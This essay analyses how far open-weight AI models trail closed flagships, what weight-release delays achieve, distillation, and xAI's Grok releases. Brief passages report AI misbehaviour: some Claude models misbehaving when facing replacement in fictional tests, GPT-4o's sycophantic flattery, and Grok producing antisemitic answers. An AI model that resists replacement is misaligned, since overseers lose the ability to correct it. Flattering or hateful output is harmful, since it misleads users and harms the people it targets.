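The vertical gap also fluctuates. In October, K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. According to a Chinese-language commentary on the model by She Zongming (2026), Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that change may reflect the index itself, whose tests vary between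 versions. Raschka instead used the same company's Progress Index, because it keeps a common scale over time.

### The estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI drew one line through the best closed models since 2023 and another through the best open ones, and found that the open line trailed by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI's headline gives the average as about three months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, was on a par with the best closed model of the day.

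Epoch AI changed its method for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test, because an open model can pass it while probably being slightly worse. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The choice of standard shifts the estimate by more than the apparent rise from three months to four, and the three- and four-month figures were calculated with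 different methods.

CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind closed flagships, based on benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, some of them private. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the makers of a programming benchmark called WeirdML, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given benchmark score and an open model matching it. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

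There are three main estimates for hacking. The first is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The British institute tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks and found it comparable to closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that it thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations.

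CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability on par with that of a closed model from February, four months earlier, and its overall ability on par with that of one from December, six months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at 6 to 7 months.

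| Estimate | Date | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
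| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 on short tasks, up to 7 on long attacks |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Raschka found that several earlier flagship open models were also two to six months behind when their weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

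These figures don't measure how dangerous the open models are. Although GLM-5.3 was half a year behind at hacking, Epoch AI used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro is two to eight months behind closed models, depending on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as closed models that were two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the Intelligence Index, gives a lag of 2.2 months. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven on long attacks. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months overall.

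Results differ most between public and private questions. Developers can tune a model for a public benchmark, or train on its questions by accident. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 74% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them after seeing DeepSeek's scores. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the latest in that series, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

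*How far behind are open models* gives two reasons the private tests may exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting firms, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Some private questions have also reached developers of closed models, which would inflate those developers' scores. The paper still suggests that the lag in real work is larger than the tests show, because the big closed labs learn more from paying customers. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the models itself, and still found lags of six and eight months.

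Missing open models push the estimates up. A model needs results on enough benchmarks to get an ECI score, and in October 2025 Epoch AI did not yet have enough for two recent open models, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2. It warned that this probably made the current gap look larger than it was.

Unreleased closed models have the opposite effect. Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that companies may have better models than the ones they sell. If so, the public figures understate the real lead for people preparing defences, who would like to know about an ability when it first exists. This doesn't affect the comparison with a release delay, because the lag and the delay are both measured from the date the closed model goes on sale.

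The lag also depends on what people ask the models to do. In July 2026 it was almost zero for pleasant, well-written answers, but not for breaking into computers. On the day Kimi K3 launched, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it had outranked the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model only weeks before, on the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Eight days later, Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 had scored 32.2% in the British and American hacking tests, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

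It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* found that it has grown since its low around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it has shrunk since its peak of 9.8 months around the release of DeepSeek-V3. V3 came out less than four weeks before R1, so the trend depends heavily on the starting point. AISI found that the lag in hacking has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

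All of these estimates measure how long open models took to catch up, so they leave out any closed model that nobody has matched yet. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months may not hold for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In CAISI's July tests of exploit-writing, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview three months earlier, so the lag behind it was already at least three months and still growing.

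### How other developers catch up

Withholding a flagship's weights blocks only one way for its abilities to spread. Other companies can still train a model from scratch, and their job is easier than the leader's was because they know the ability is possible and can often read about methods that work. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it trained the model. DeepSeek matched the preview 130 days later with R1, and published both the weights and a description of the method.

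Followers also use much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 86 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out six and a half months later with a slightly higher ECI. Epoch AI labels the Grok figure speculative, but only a very large error would change the conclusion that Kimi K2.5 took far less computing power. Steady improvement in algorithms cannot explain a saving that large. At the rate Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition, where the computing power needed halves every nine months, it would give a factor of less than two over the period. xAI may have used far more computing power than it needed, Moonshot may have had a much better design, or Moonshot may have used other companies' models to help develop its own.

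The last possibility is distillation. A developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and throws out the bad answers, perhaps by running the code or checking the arithmetic. It then fine-tunes its own model on the rest. The developer needs access to the stronger model's service, but not its weights.

A release delay does nothing to prevent distillation, because the company sells access to the model throughout the delay and a competitor can start collecting its answers on launch day. The company can forbid distillation in its terms, look for suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it would need these measures whether or not it planned to publish the weights.

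The practice extends beyond China. In April 2026, Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that xAI had used OpenAI's models in training its own. xAI's licence for Grok 2 forbids other developers from using Grok to train their models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. She Zongming identifies the agencies as the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms.

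#### How much distillation contributes

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching up is due to distillation, and the sources quoted here all have an interest in the answer. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to one US official, Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own architecture and denies copying existing models.

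In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese companies released small, fast models but no new flagship. Some people took this as proof that the Chinese labs had depended on copying. Moonshot then launched K3.1 Pro, which She Zongming regards as a direct counterexample.

Neither inference is safe. Two months is not a long wait between flagships, and Moonshot could have gathered the answers it wanted before the defences improved, or evaded them afterwards. K3.1 Pro shows that a Chinese lab could still make a large advance under the new conditions, but not how large the advance would have been without them.

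A better test for distillation would compare a model's hacking ability with its general ability. A distilled model learns from the answers its developer collected from other models, and closed models often refuse to write exploits, so a heavily distilled model might be good in general but poor at hacking. Kimi K3 fits that description, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for its weak hacking results. But a company that cared more about ordinary programming than about hacking would produce the same pattern.

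Better defences against distillation at a few American companies could lengthen the lag considerably, but only if open-weight developers catch up mainly by distilling closed models rather than by training independently. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which open-weight developers cannot easily collect from copies running on other people's machines.

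### The shorter of the two waits

When a company launches a closed flagship with an ability that no open-weight model has, the ability becomes downloadable after min(*D*, *L*) months, where *D* is the delay before the company releases the weights and *L* is the time other open-weight models take to catch up. The company's release changes this date only if it comes first, in which case the ability becomes downloadable *L* − *D* months earlier than it otherwise would have.

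| Release delay *D* | Catch-up lag *L* | Months until people can download the ability | What the company's release changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 4 | Nothing, since it comes eight months after a rival's |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | Nothing, since it comes four months after a rival's |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | The ability is out one month early |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | The ability is out five months early |

All the published estimates of how long open-weight models take to match a closed flagship are shorter than twelve months. Whichever estimate is right, a twelve-month delay gives the same protection as never publishing the model.

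As long as *L* stays below twelve, this result supports both sides. Those who favour openness can rightly say that publishing after twelve months is no less safe than keeping the weights private for ever, and those worried about misuse can rightly reply that the last four or eight months of the delay protected nobody.

The effect of the three-month delay depends on which estimate is right. If open-weight models match a closed flagship after four months, Epoch AI's average, publishing the weights at three months makes the ability available to everyone only about one month sooner. If they take eight months, CAISI's estimate, publishing makes it available five months sooner, which could remove most of the time that defenders would otherwise have had.

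A company has to choose *D* before it knows *L*, and a delay longer than the average lag can still be too short. If the lag is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 16 months, the average is a little over nine months, but a company that waits twelve months has a one in three chance of publishing four months before anyone else would have. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, so if OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights after a year, it would have released that level of ability about two months early.

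#### Different skills, different lags

Each of a flagship's abilities has its own *L*. If a company delays publication by six months, and the lag is four months for general ability and seven for hacking, then people will already have had an equally good general model for two months when the company publishes, but the release will give them the hacking ability a month sooner than they would otherwise have had it. An overall score such as the ECI would not show this, so the company would have to check each ability it worries about separately, as with the comparison of marginal risk.

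Several open models might also match the flagship on different skills without any one of them matching it on all. A person can switch between models, but an agent that has to plan, write code and read images during a single task may need one model that does all three well. For such uses, *L* is at least as long as open models take to match the flagship on the slowest skill. Epoch AI, for example, found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

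In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI within a year. Someone without a server might therefore have to wait up to a year for a comparable model, and publishing a model as large as Grok 2 would not shorten that wait.

#### Models that were not in the lead

The average lags are for the best closed models. A flagship that launches behind its rivals has a shorter lag, and if an open model is already as good, the lag is zero. Grok 3 scored 138.0 in the October 2025 edition of the ECI, below the 140.6 of OpenAI's o1, which was two months older. But Grok 4 was close to the best models when it launched.

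For each Grok, the table lists an open-weight model with a higher ECI. The lag is an upper limit, because another open-weight model may have reached that Grok's score sooner. Epoch AI rescales the index between editions, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Closed model | Its ECI | Open-weight model with a higher ECI | Lag, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2, August 2024 | 130.3 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (132.3) | 4½ months |
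| Grok 3, February 2025 | 138.0 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (139.6) | 3½ months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148.2) | 6½ months |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's 2025 table and the third from its 2026 table. The Grok 2 score is for a version from December 2024, only two weeks older than DeepSeek-V3. On Epoch AI's lenient standard, the lags could be much shorter. Llama 3.1 405B came out three weeks before Grok 2 and scored about two points lower. A Qwen model from Alibaba came within two points of Grok 4 about two weeks after Grok 4 launched.

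xAI published Grok 2 after twelve months and had not published Grok 3 after twenty-one. In both cases the delay was far longer than the lag, so by this measure xAI's decision to wait did not keep either level of ability from the public for a single extra day. People could download a model with Grok 3's overall ability about nine months before the date Musk promised for Grok 3 itself.

#### A lag that depends on other companies' choices

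*L* depends partly on rivals' release policies. If rival *j* takes *cⱼ* months to match the flagship and then waits *dⱼ* months before publishing its weights, *L* is the smallest *cⱼ* + *dⱼ* among the rivals.

Suppose one rival matches the flagship in two months but never publishes its weights, and another takes six months and publishes at once. Open-weight models then lag the flagship by six months. If the first rival starts publishing after a one-month delay, the lag falls to three months for every company at the front. If it waits twelve months instead, its weights come out after fourteen months and the lag stays at six.

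Other closed companies could copy xAI's twelve-month delay without speeding up the spread of any ability, provided open developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai keep publishing at once. If the open developers adopted the delay too, the second rival would publish after eighteen months instead of six. The original company's own release, at twelve months, would then come first, so the delay would determine when the public gets the ability.

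Developers can change their policies on publishing weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B when it was on a par with the best closed models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through a service. The same is true of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, although Alibaba has published many other models. Amazon moved from closed to open weights with Ergo. If a few of the companies that now publish their best models stopped, a lag of four months could become a year even if developers kept learning to build such models just as quickly.

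## What an old flagship adds when its weights appear

Eight months before xAI published Grok 2's weights, people could already download a model with a higher overall score. The release might still have added something, since two models with similar scores can be good at different things. Researchers may also want to study a model because many people used it, even if better ones exist.

### Grok-1 and Grok 2 beside their open rivals

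Grok-1 was much closer to the best open models of its day than Grok 2 was. According to the Vector Institute, it was the largest language model anyone had made public as of March 2024, about 4.5 times the size of Meta's Llama 2 70B and 6.7 times that of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Synthedia's *Grok-1.5 Closes Gap with OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic* gives its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, as 73%, which was about a point above Mixtral's. Grok-1 had a clearer lead on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where it scored 63.2% against 54.8% for the version of Mixtral trained to follow instructions.

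Any lead Grok-1 had was brief. Ten days after xAI published it, the software company Databricks published DBRX, which scored 73.7% on MMLU and 70.1% on HumanEval. Mixtral may also not have been the strongest rival, since Alibaba had published a larger model, Qwen1.5-72B, the month before.

The Vector Institute's own test was less favorable to Grok-1. xAI's code ran so slowly that the institute's engineers tried only three MMLU subjects. Grok-1 narrowly beat Mixtral in high-school mathematics (39.6% to 38.5%) but lost in college mathematics (41% to 46%) and global facts (44% to 51%). The last two subjects have only 100 questions each, so chance could account for gaps of that size. The engineers called the results "underwhelming" for a model that needs so much hardware, which is fair even if Grok-1 was actually as good as Mixtral. At most, Grok-1 slightly improved on the best performance available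 from open models, on some tests, for ten days.

xAI never published the weights of Grok-1.5, which would have raised that level further. According to Synthedia, Grok-1.5 scored 81.3% on MMLU and 50.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems on which Grok-1 scored 23.9%.

The table gives historical scores for the open-weight models available around each release. The ECI figures come from the May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index.

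| Period | Open-weight model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Llama 2 70B | MMLU | 69.8% |
| March 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B | MMLU | 71.9% |
| March 2024 | Grok-1 | MMLU | 73.0% |
| March 2024 (ten days later) | DBRX | MMLU | 73.7% |
| August 2025 | Grok 2 | ECI | 130.8 |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | ECI | 138.9 |
| August 2025 | Kimi K2 | ECI | 140.6 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | ECI | 140.8 |
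| August 2025 | Qwen3-235B, thinking version | ECI | 145.8 |
| August 2025 | GLM-4.5 | ECI | No score |

Grok 2 did not raise the capability of the best open models. It was 15 points behind the Qwen3 model, which is nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and too large to attribute to measurement error. Epoch AI has no score for GLM-4.5, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* puts it roughly level with Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's models at about that time.

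Even some small models had caught up. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131.2 and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131.1, both slightly above Grok 2. Gemma has a tenth as many weights as Grok 2, and by Epoch AI's estimates, training it took about a thirteenth of the computing power. A large model usually stores more obscure facts than a small one with the same score, so Grok 2 may still be the better choice for some questions, but there seems to be little reason to choose it for most other work.

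### How much the wait cost

Grok 2 would have compared much better with other open-weight models if xAI had published its weights a year earlier. The next table compares each Grok with the best ECI-scored open-weight model available on three dates: the Grok's own launch, its successor's launch, and the date xAI published the weights of Grok 2 or had promised to publish those of Grok 3.

| If xAI had published the weights | Grok 2 | Grok 3 |
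|---|---|---|
| At the model's launch | 1.8 points ahead | 0.7 points behind |
| At its successor's launch | 9.0 points behind | 3.0 points behind |
| On the actual or promised date | 15.0 points behind | 9.0 points behind |

The launch-day scores are effectively tied, because the index is not accurate to within a point or two. The Grok 2 score is for a version from December 2024, and the model xAI launched that August may have been weaker. But publishing Grok 2 at launch would at least have given people a model comparable with Llama 3.1 405B, then the best open model.

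Even if xAI had followed Musk's rule and published Grok 2's weights the day Grok 3 came out, the model would have been well behind the best open models, including DeepSeek's R1, released four weeks earlier. xAI waited another six months, which made Grok 2 less useful. Grok 3 would have fared better under the rule, because Grok 4 replaced it after only five months.

### The cost of running them

Grok-1 and Grok 2 need about the same amount of GPU memory. Willison estimated that Grok-1 would need 320 gigabytes, and xAI specifies eight GPUs with more than 40 gigabytes each for Grok 2, which adds up to slightly more. xAI also warns that Grok 2's 500-gigabyte download may need several attempts.

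Grok-1 also needs a lot of computation for each word. xAI's *Grok-1 (314B)* reports that 86 billion weights are active at a time, more than Llama 2 70B has in total. A firm that replaced Llama 2 with Grok-1 would therefore have needed more memory and computation to gain about three points on MMLU.

The comparison is even less favourable for Grok 2. At one byte per weight, Gemma 3 27B takes up about 27 gigabytes and fits on one of the eight GPUs that Grok 2 needs.

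Organisations will put up with heavy hardware requirements for a good enough model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, three times as much as Grok 2 (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Three days after launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because strong demand had left it short of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own machines. xAI could have gained from this too if it had published a model that was still in high demand.

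### Who uses Grok 2

On 24 August 2026, a year and a day after the release, the Hugging Face page for Grok 2 showed 7,813 downloads in the previous month. It listed seven fine-tuned versions, ten compressed versions and one merge, which combines the weights of two or more models. No hosting firm on the site offered the model.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in the same month as Grok 2's weights, had more than 3 million downloads a month at another point in 2026. That is nearly 400 times Grok 2's figure, though the ratio is only approximate because the dates differ. Grok 2's hardware requirements account for some of the gap, and its licence's ban on training other models may also deter people.

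Download counts are a poor measure of use. A hosting firm can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated test can download it every night without anyone using it. The count on a model's Hugging Face page leaves out copies shared between colleagues or downloaded from other sites, and Hugging Face counts downloads of compressed versions separately. Grok-1's downloads are even harder to count because xAI first distributed it as a torrent.

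Grok 2's download count, though, probably overstates how often people downloaded the whole model. If all 7,813 downloads had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent out 3.9 petabytes in a month for a model that hardly anyone has the machines to run. Many were probably partial downloads or automated checks.

The number of fine-tuned versions is better evidence, because each one took work to make. Companies often keep theirs private, so the true total is higher than seven. Still, a model that many developers were building on would have far more public versions after a year, and at least one firm would be selling access to it.

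### What researchers learned from Grok-1

Grok-1 proved useful for research that had little to do with how good the model was. Engineers hoped that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model would specialise, but the experts could also end up doing much the same job. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) investigated which of these happened in Grok-1, Mixtral and DeepSeek's much smaller DeepSeekMoE.

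For an input *x*, a layer of experts produces

*y* = Σ *g*ₙ(*x*) *E*ₙ(*x*)

where *E*ₙ(*x*) is the output of expert *n* and *g*ₙ(*x*) is the share it gets from the router, the component that picks experts for each token. In Grok-1, six of the eight shares are zero for any given token.

Lo and colleagues first compared the experts by their weights alone, treating each expert's weights as one long list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity between lists. This similarity is 1 for lists with the same pattern and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Mixtral's experts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4, and Grok-1's scored close to 0. Because two experts might contain the same processing units in a different order, the researchers also searched for the order that made each pair most alike. Even then, the similarity in Grok-1 was only about 0.01.

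Next, they ran text through the models and switched on every expert in a layer, including those the router had not picked. Although Grok-1's experts have unrelated weights, their outputs were very similar. Lo and colleagues suspect that each expert is so large that it learned a bit of everything. This evidence comes mainly from a six-word input, so it is tentative. If the finding holds up, most of Grok-1's experts would be duplicating one another, which might help explain why such a large model scored only about as well as Mixtral.

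Lo and colleagues also found no link in Grok-1 between the size of an expert's output and the router's choice of experts. Mixtral's router usually chose the experts with the largest outputs, and DeepSeekMoE's did so to a lesser extent, so Lo and colleagues suggest that engineers could design routers around output size. The Grok-1 result gives engineers reason to test this first on a model of similar design.

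The comparison also suggests how Mistral made Mixtral, which the company has not disclosed. DeepSeek and xAI trained all their experts from scratch, and those experts are dissimilar. Mixtral's eight experts are more alike and resemble the corresponding part of an earlier Mistral model, so Mistral may have started them all as copies of that part.

Researchers needed the weights for this work because a hosted service returns text, not each expert's output. But they did not need a current flagship. Grok-1 was valuable because it was a third design, much larger than the other two, and it would have been almost as valuable a year later.

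### A capable tool and a system people used

Each new open release makes an old flagship less attractive as a tool but not as an object of study, because researchers need the version that people used. The weights may become more interesting with age if historians or courts start asking what answers people got from an AI system in 2024.

xAI's first release was poorly suited to such study. The Vector Institute gave Grok-1 a set of prompts designed to draw out offensive text and scored the results for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1.

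| Model | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.222 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.255 |
| Grok-1 | 0.355 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.378 |

Grok-1 looks considerably worse than OpenAI's models on toxicity, and the engineers wondered whether xAI had intended this, since it advertised Grok as having a rebellious streak. But the engineers had tested the base model, and developers usually reduce toxicity in later training, so the result is weak evidence about the chatbot that X subscribers were using.

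### What Grok 3 would add in December 2026

In August 2025 Beebom expected Grok 3 to make "some buzz" among open models when its weights came out. That was reasonable at the time, given the model's results at its launch in February 2025. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 scored 52% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without extended reasoning. The next best model outside the Grok family was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3, with 39%. A reasoning version of Grok 3 scored 85% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 80% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

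Open models have since surpassed Grok 3. Its ECI is 139.2, about level with gpt-oss-120b, which has less than half as many weights as Grok 2. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scored 151.6. Moonshot has since released the weights of two stronger models, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, so Grok 3 would now be more than 12 points behind the best open model.

That comparison may be slightly unfair to Grok 3, because its ECI score seems to be for the model without extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 to reason, scores 6.7 points higher than V3. With the same gain, Grok 3 would score about 146, level with the Qwen3 model from July 2025 and nearly six points below Kimi K2.6. An old model can beat a better one on a particular task, but Grok 3 is very unlikely to be better overall.

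Grok 3 would probably also be expensive to run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, nearly twelve times as many as for Grok 2, which suggests a much larger model. If Grok 3 were the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, holding the weights at one byte each would take 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and anyone with that many GPUs could run Kimi K3 instead.

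xAI might do more good by publishing Grok 3 mini, a smaller model that Musk's promise did not mention. Grok 3 mini's reasoning version came within a point of its larger sibling on GPQA, and its ECI of 141.2 is higher than the score for Grok 3 itself. It would still have to compete with gpt-oss-120b, which scores about the same and has been available since August 2025.

The better reason to publish Grok 3 is that so many people encountered it on X. In July 2025 Grok gave antisemitic answers there and called itself MechaHitler. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that xAI blamed outdated code, which it said it had removed. Grok 3 was probably the model involved, since it was xAI's flagship until Grok 4 launched that month. With Grok 3's weights, but not Grok 2's, researchers could test how readily the model produces such answers under different instructions. This would help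 show whether the code was the whole explanation.

For that, xAI would have to publish the post-trained model that answered users in July 2025, identify the version, and supply the instructions it ran with. A base model, like the one xAI released in March 2024, would be of little use.

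## What other developers do with old models, and whether a pledge binds

No one can study the Grok 3 that answered users in July 2025 unless xAI still has that version and chooses to publish it. The industry has no established custom of publishing old flagships, so a company that withheld one would not stand out. Six developers handle their flagships in quite different ways.

| Developer | What it does with the flagship | What people can download | Time from launch to published weights |
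|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps the weights private | No Claude model | No plan to publish |
| OpenAI | Keeps GPT-4's weights private | Separate models, gpt-oss | No plan to publish |
| Google | Keeps Gemini's weights private | Separate models, Gemma | No plan to publish |
| Moonshot | Publishes the weights soon after launch | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 11 and 12 days |
| Baidu | Published ERNIE 4.5 on a date it had set beforehand | ERNIE 4.5 | 3½ months |
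| xAI | Publishes some old flagships and promises others | Grok-1 and Grok 2 | 4 and 12 months, and over 21 so far for Grok 3 |

Of the six, only xAI has made a general promise to publish a flagship once it has a newer one.

### Keeping the weights without publishing them

Anthropic has made the most detailed promise about old models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it interviews the model about its development and use and stores the transcript with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

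Anthropic gives several reasons for this. Some customers prefer a particular old model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. More speculatively, Anthropic thinks models might have morally relevant interests in what happens to them.

None of this obliges Anthropic to publish anything. *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point", which probably means through its own service. It names cost as the obstacle, since cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models Anthropic serves. But if Anthropic published the weights, other firms would cover the cost of running the models, so cost alone can't be why it keeps the weights private.

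In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised Anthropic's promise as going beyond anything seen at other labs, but he also wanted practical ways to preserve access. The promise is easy to keep because storing a model costs very little compared with serving it, and Anthropic calls it a small first step.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said something similar but much looser when OpenAI was retiring GPT-4 in the spring of 2025. In a farewell quoted by LatestLY, he promised to keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive" and give them to "some historians in the future". He may have been half joking. He named no historians and no date, and the remark covered only GPT-4.

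Some users of GPT-4o, a later model with a devoted following, have called on OpenAI to publish its weights. The post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, on OpenAI's forum, accepts losing access to GPT-4o and asks only whether OpenAI stores a retired model's weights or permanently deletes them. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly answered either request.

GPT-4o's history suggests one reason not to publish a model's weights. Shortly before Altman's farewell to GPT-4, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back because it had become too "sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI could withdraw that version because it ran the model. If it had already published the weights, people who liked the flattery could have kept using them.

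### Why a developer might train a separate open model

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are of little use to someone who misses GPT-4o and wants that particular model back. But for the developer, releasing a separate open model has advantages over releasing an old flagship.

One reason to withhold an old model's weights is secrecy. Anyone who downloads them can see how many layers and experts the model has and how its parts fit together. Lo and colleagues even inferred from Mixtral's weights how Mistral had probably made it. If a developer's current flagship reuses an old design, publishing the old model reveals part of the new one. Published weights also make distillation easier, because a competitor can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, whereas a hosted service may return only the text. The developer also can't stop the competitor by blocking its account.

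A developer can also build a separate model for publication. It can choose a size that other people's hardware can handle, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and test what an attacker could make of the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can still run that last test on an old flagship, but the size and training data are already fixed. It may also have relied on filters that aren't part of the download.

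Altman gave a less public-spirited motive in an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which came out in Musk's lawsuit and which Willison reproduces. He wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it before Stability AI or another company did. He wrote that this would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. GPT-3 itself, with 175 billion weights, was far too large to run on a home computer.

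Altman had told the board that OpenAI would like to act "soon", but the company did not publish another large language model's weights until gpt-oss, almost three years later. Musk's plans for open models have also slipped.

### Promises with short deadlines

Moonshot publishes the weights of its current flagship within two weeks of launch. Little can change at a company in that time, and customers soon find out whether it has kept its word.

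Baidu, the Chinese search company, kept a promise over a longer period. It announced in February 2025 that it would open its ERNIE 4.5 models from 30 June, launched the first of them in March, and published the weights on the promised day. This is the closest parallel to Musk's promise about Grok 3, since Baidu also named the model and said when it would be released. But Baidu gave an exact date and had less than five months to change its mind.

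xAI's own record looks similar. It published Grok-1 within a week of Musk's announcement but overran his longer estimates for Grok 2 and Grok 3. Three promises don't prove much, but it would hardly be surprising if companies found it easier to keep a promise about next week than one about next year.

### Why Grok 3 is late

xAI does not seem to have explained the delay. Outsiders can only compare the possible reasons with what the company was doing at the time.

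#### A base model shared with Grok 4

xAI may have made Grok 4 by training Grok 3's base model further. If so, publishing Grok 3 would have revealed much of Grok 4's design while Grok 4 was still on sale.

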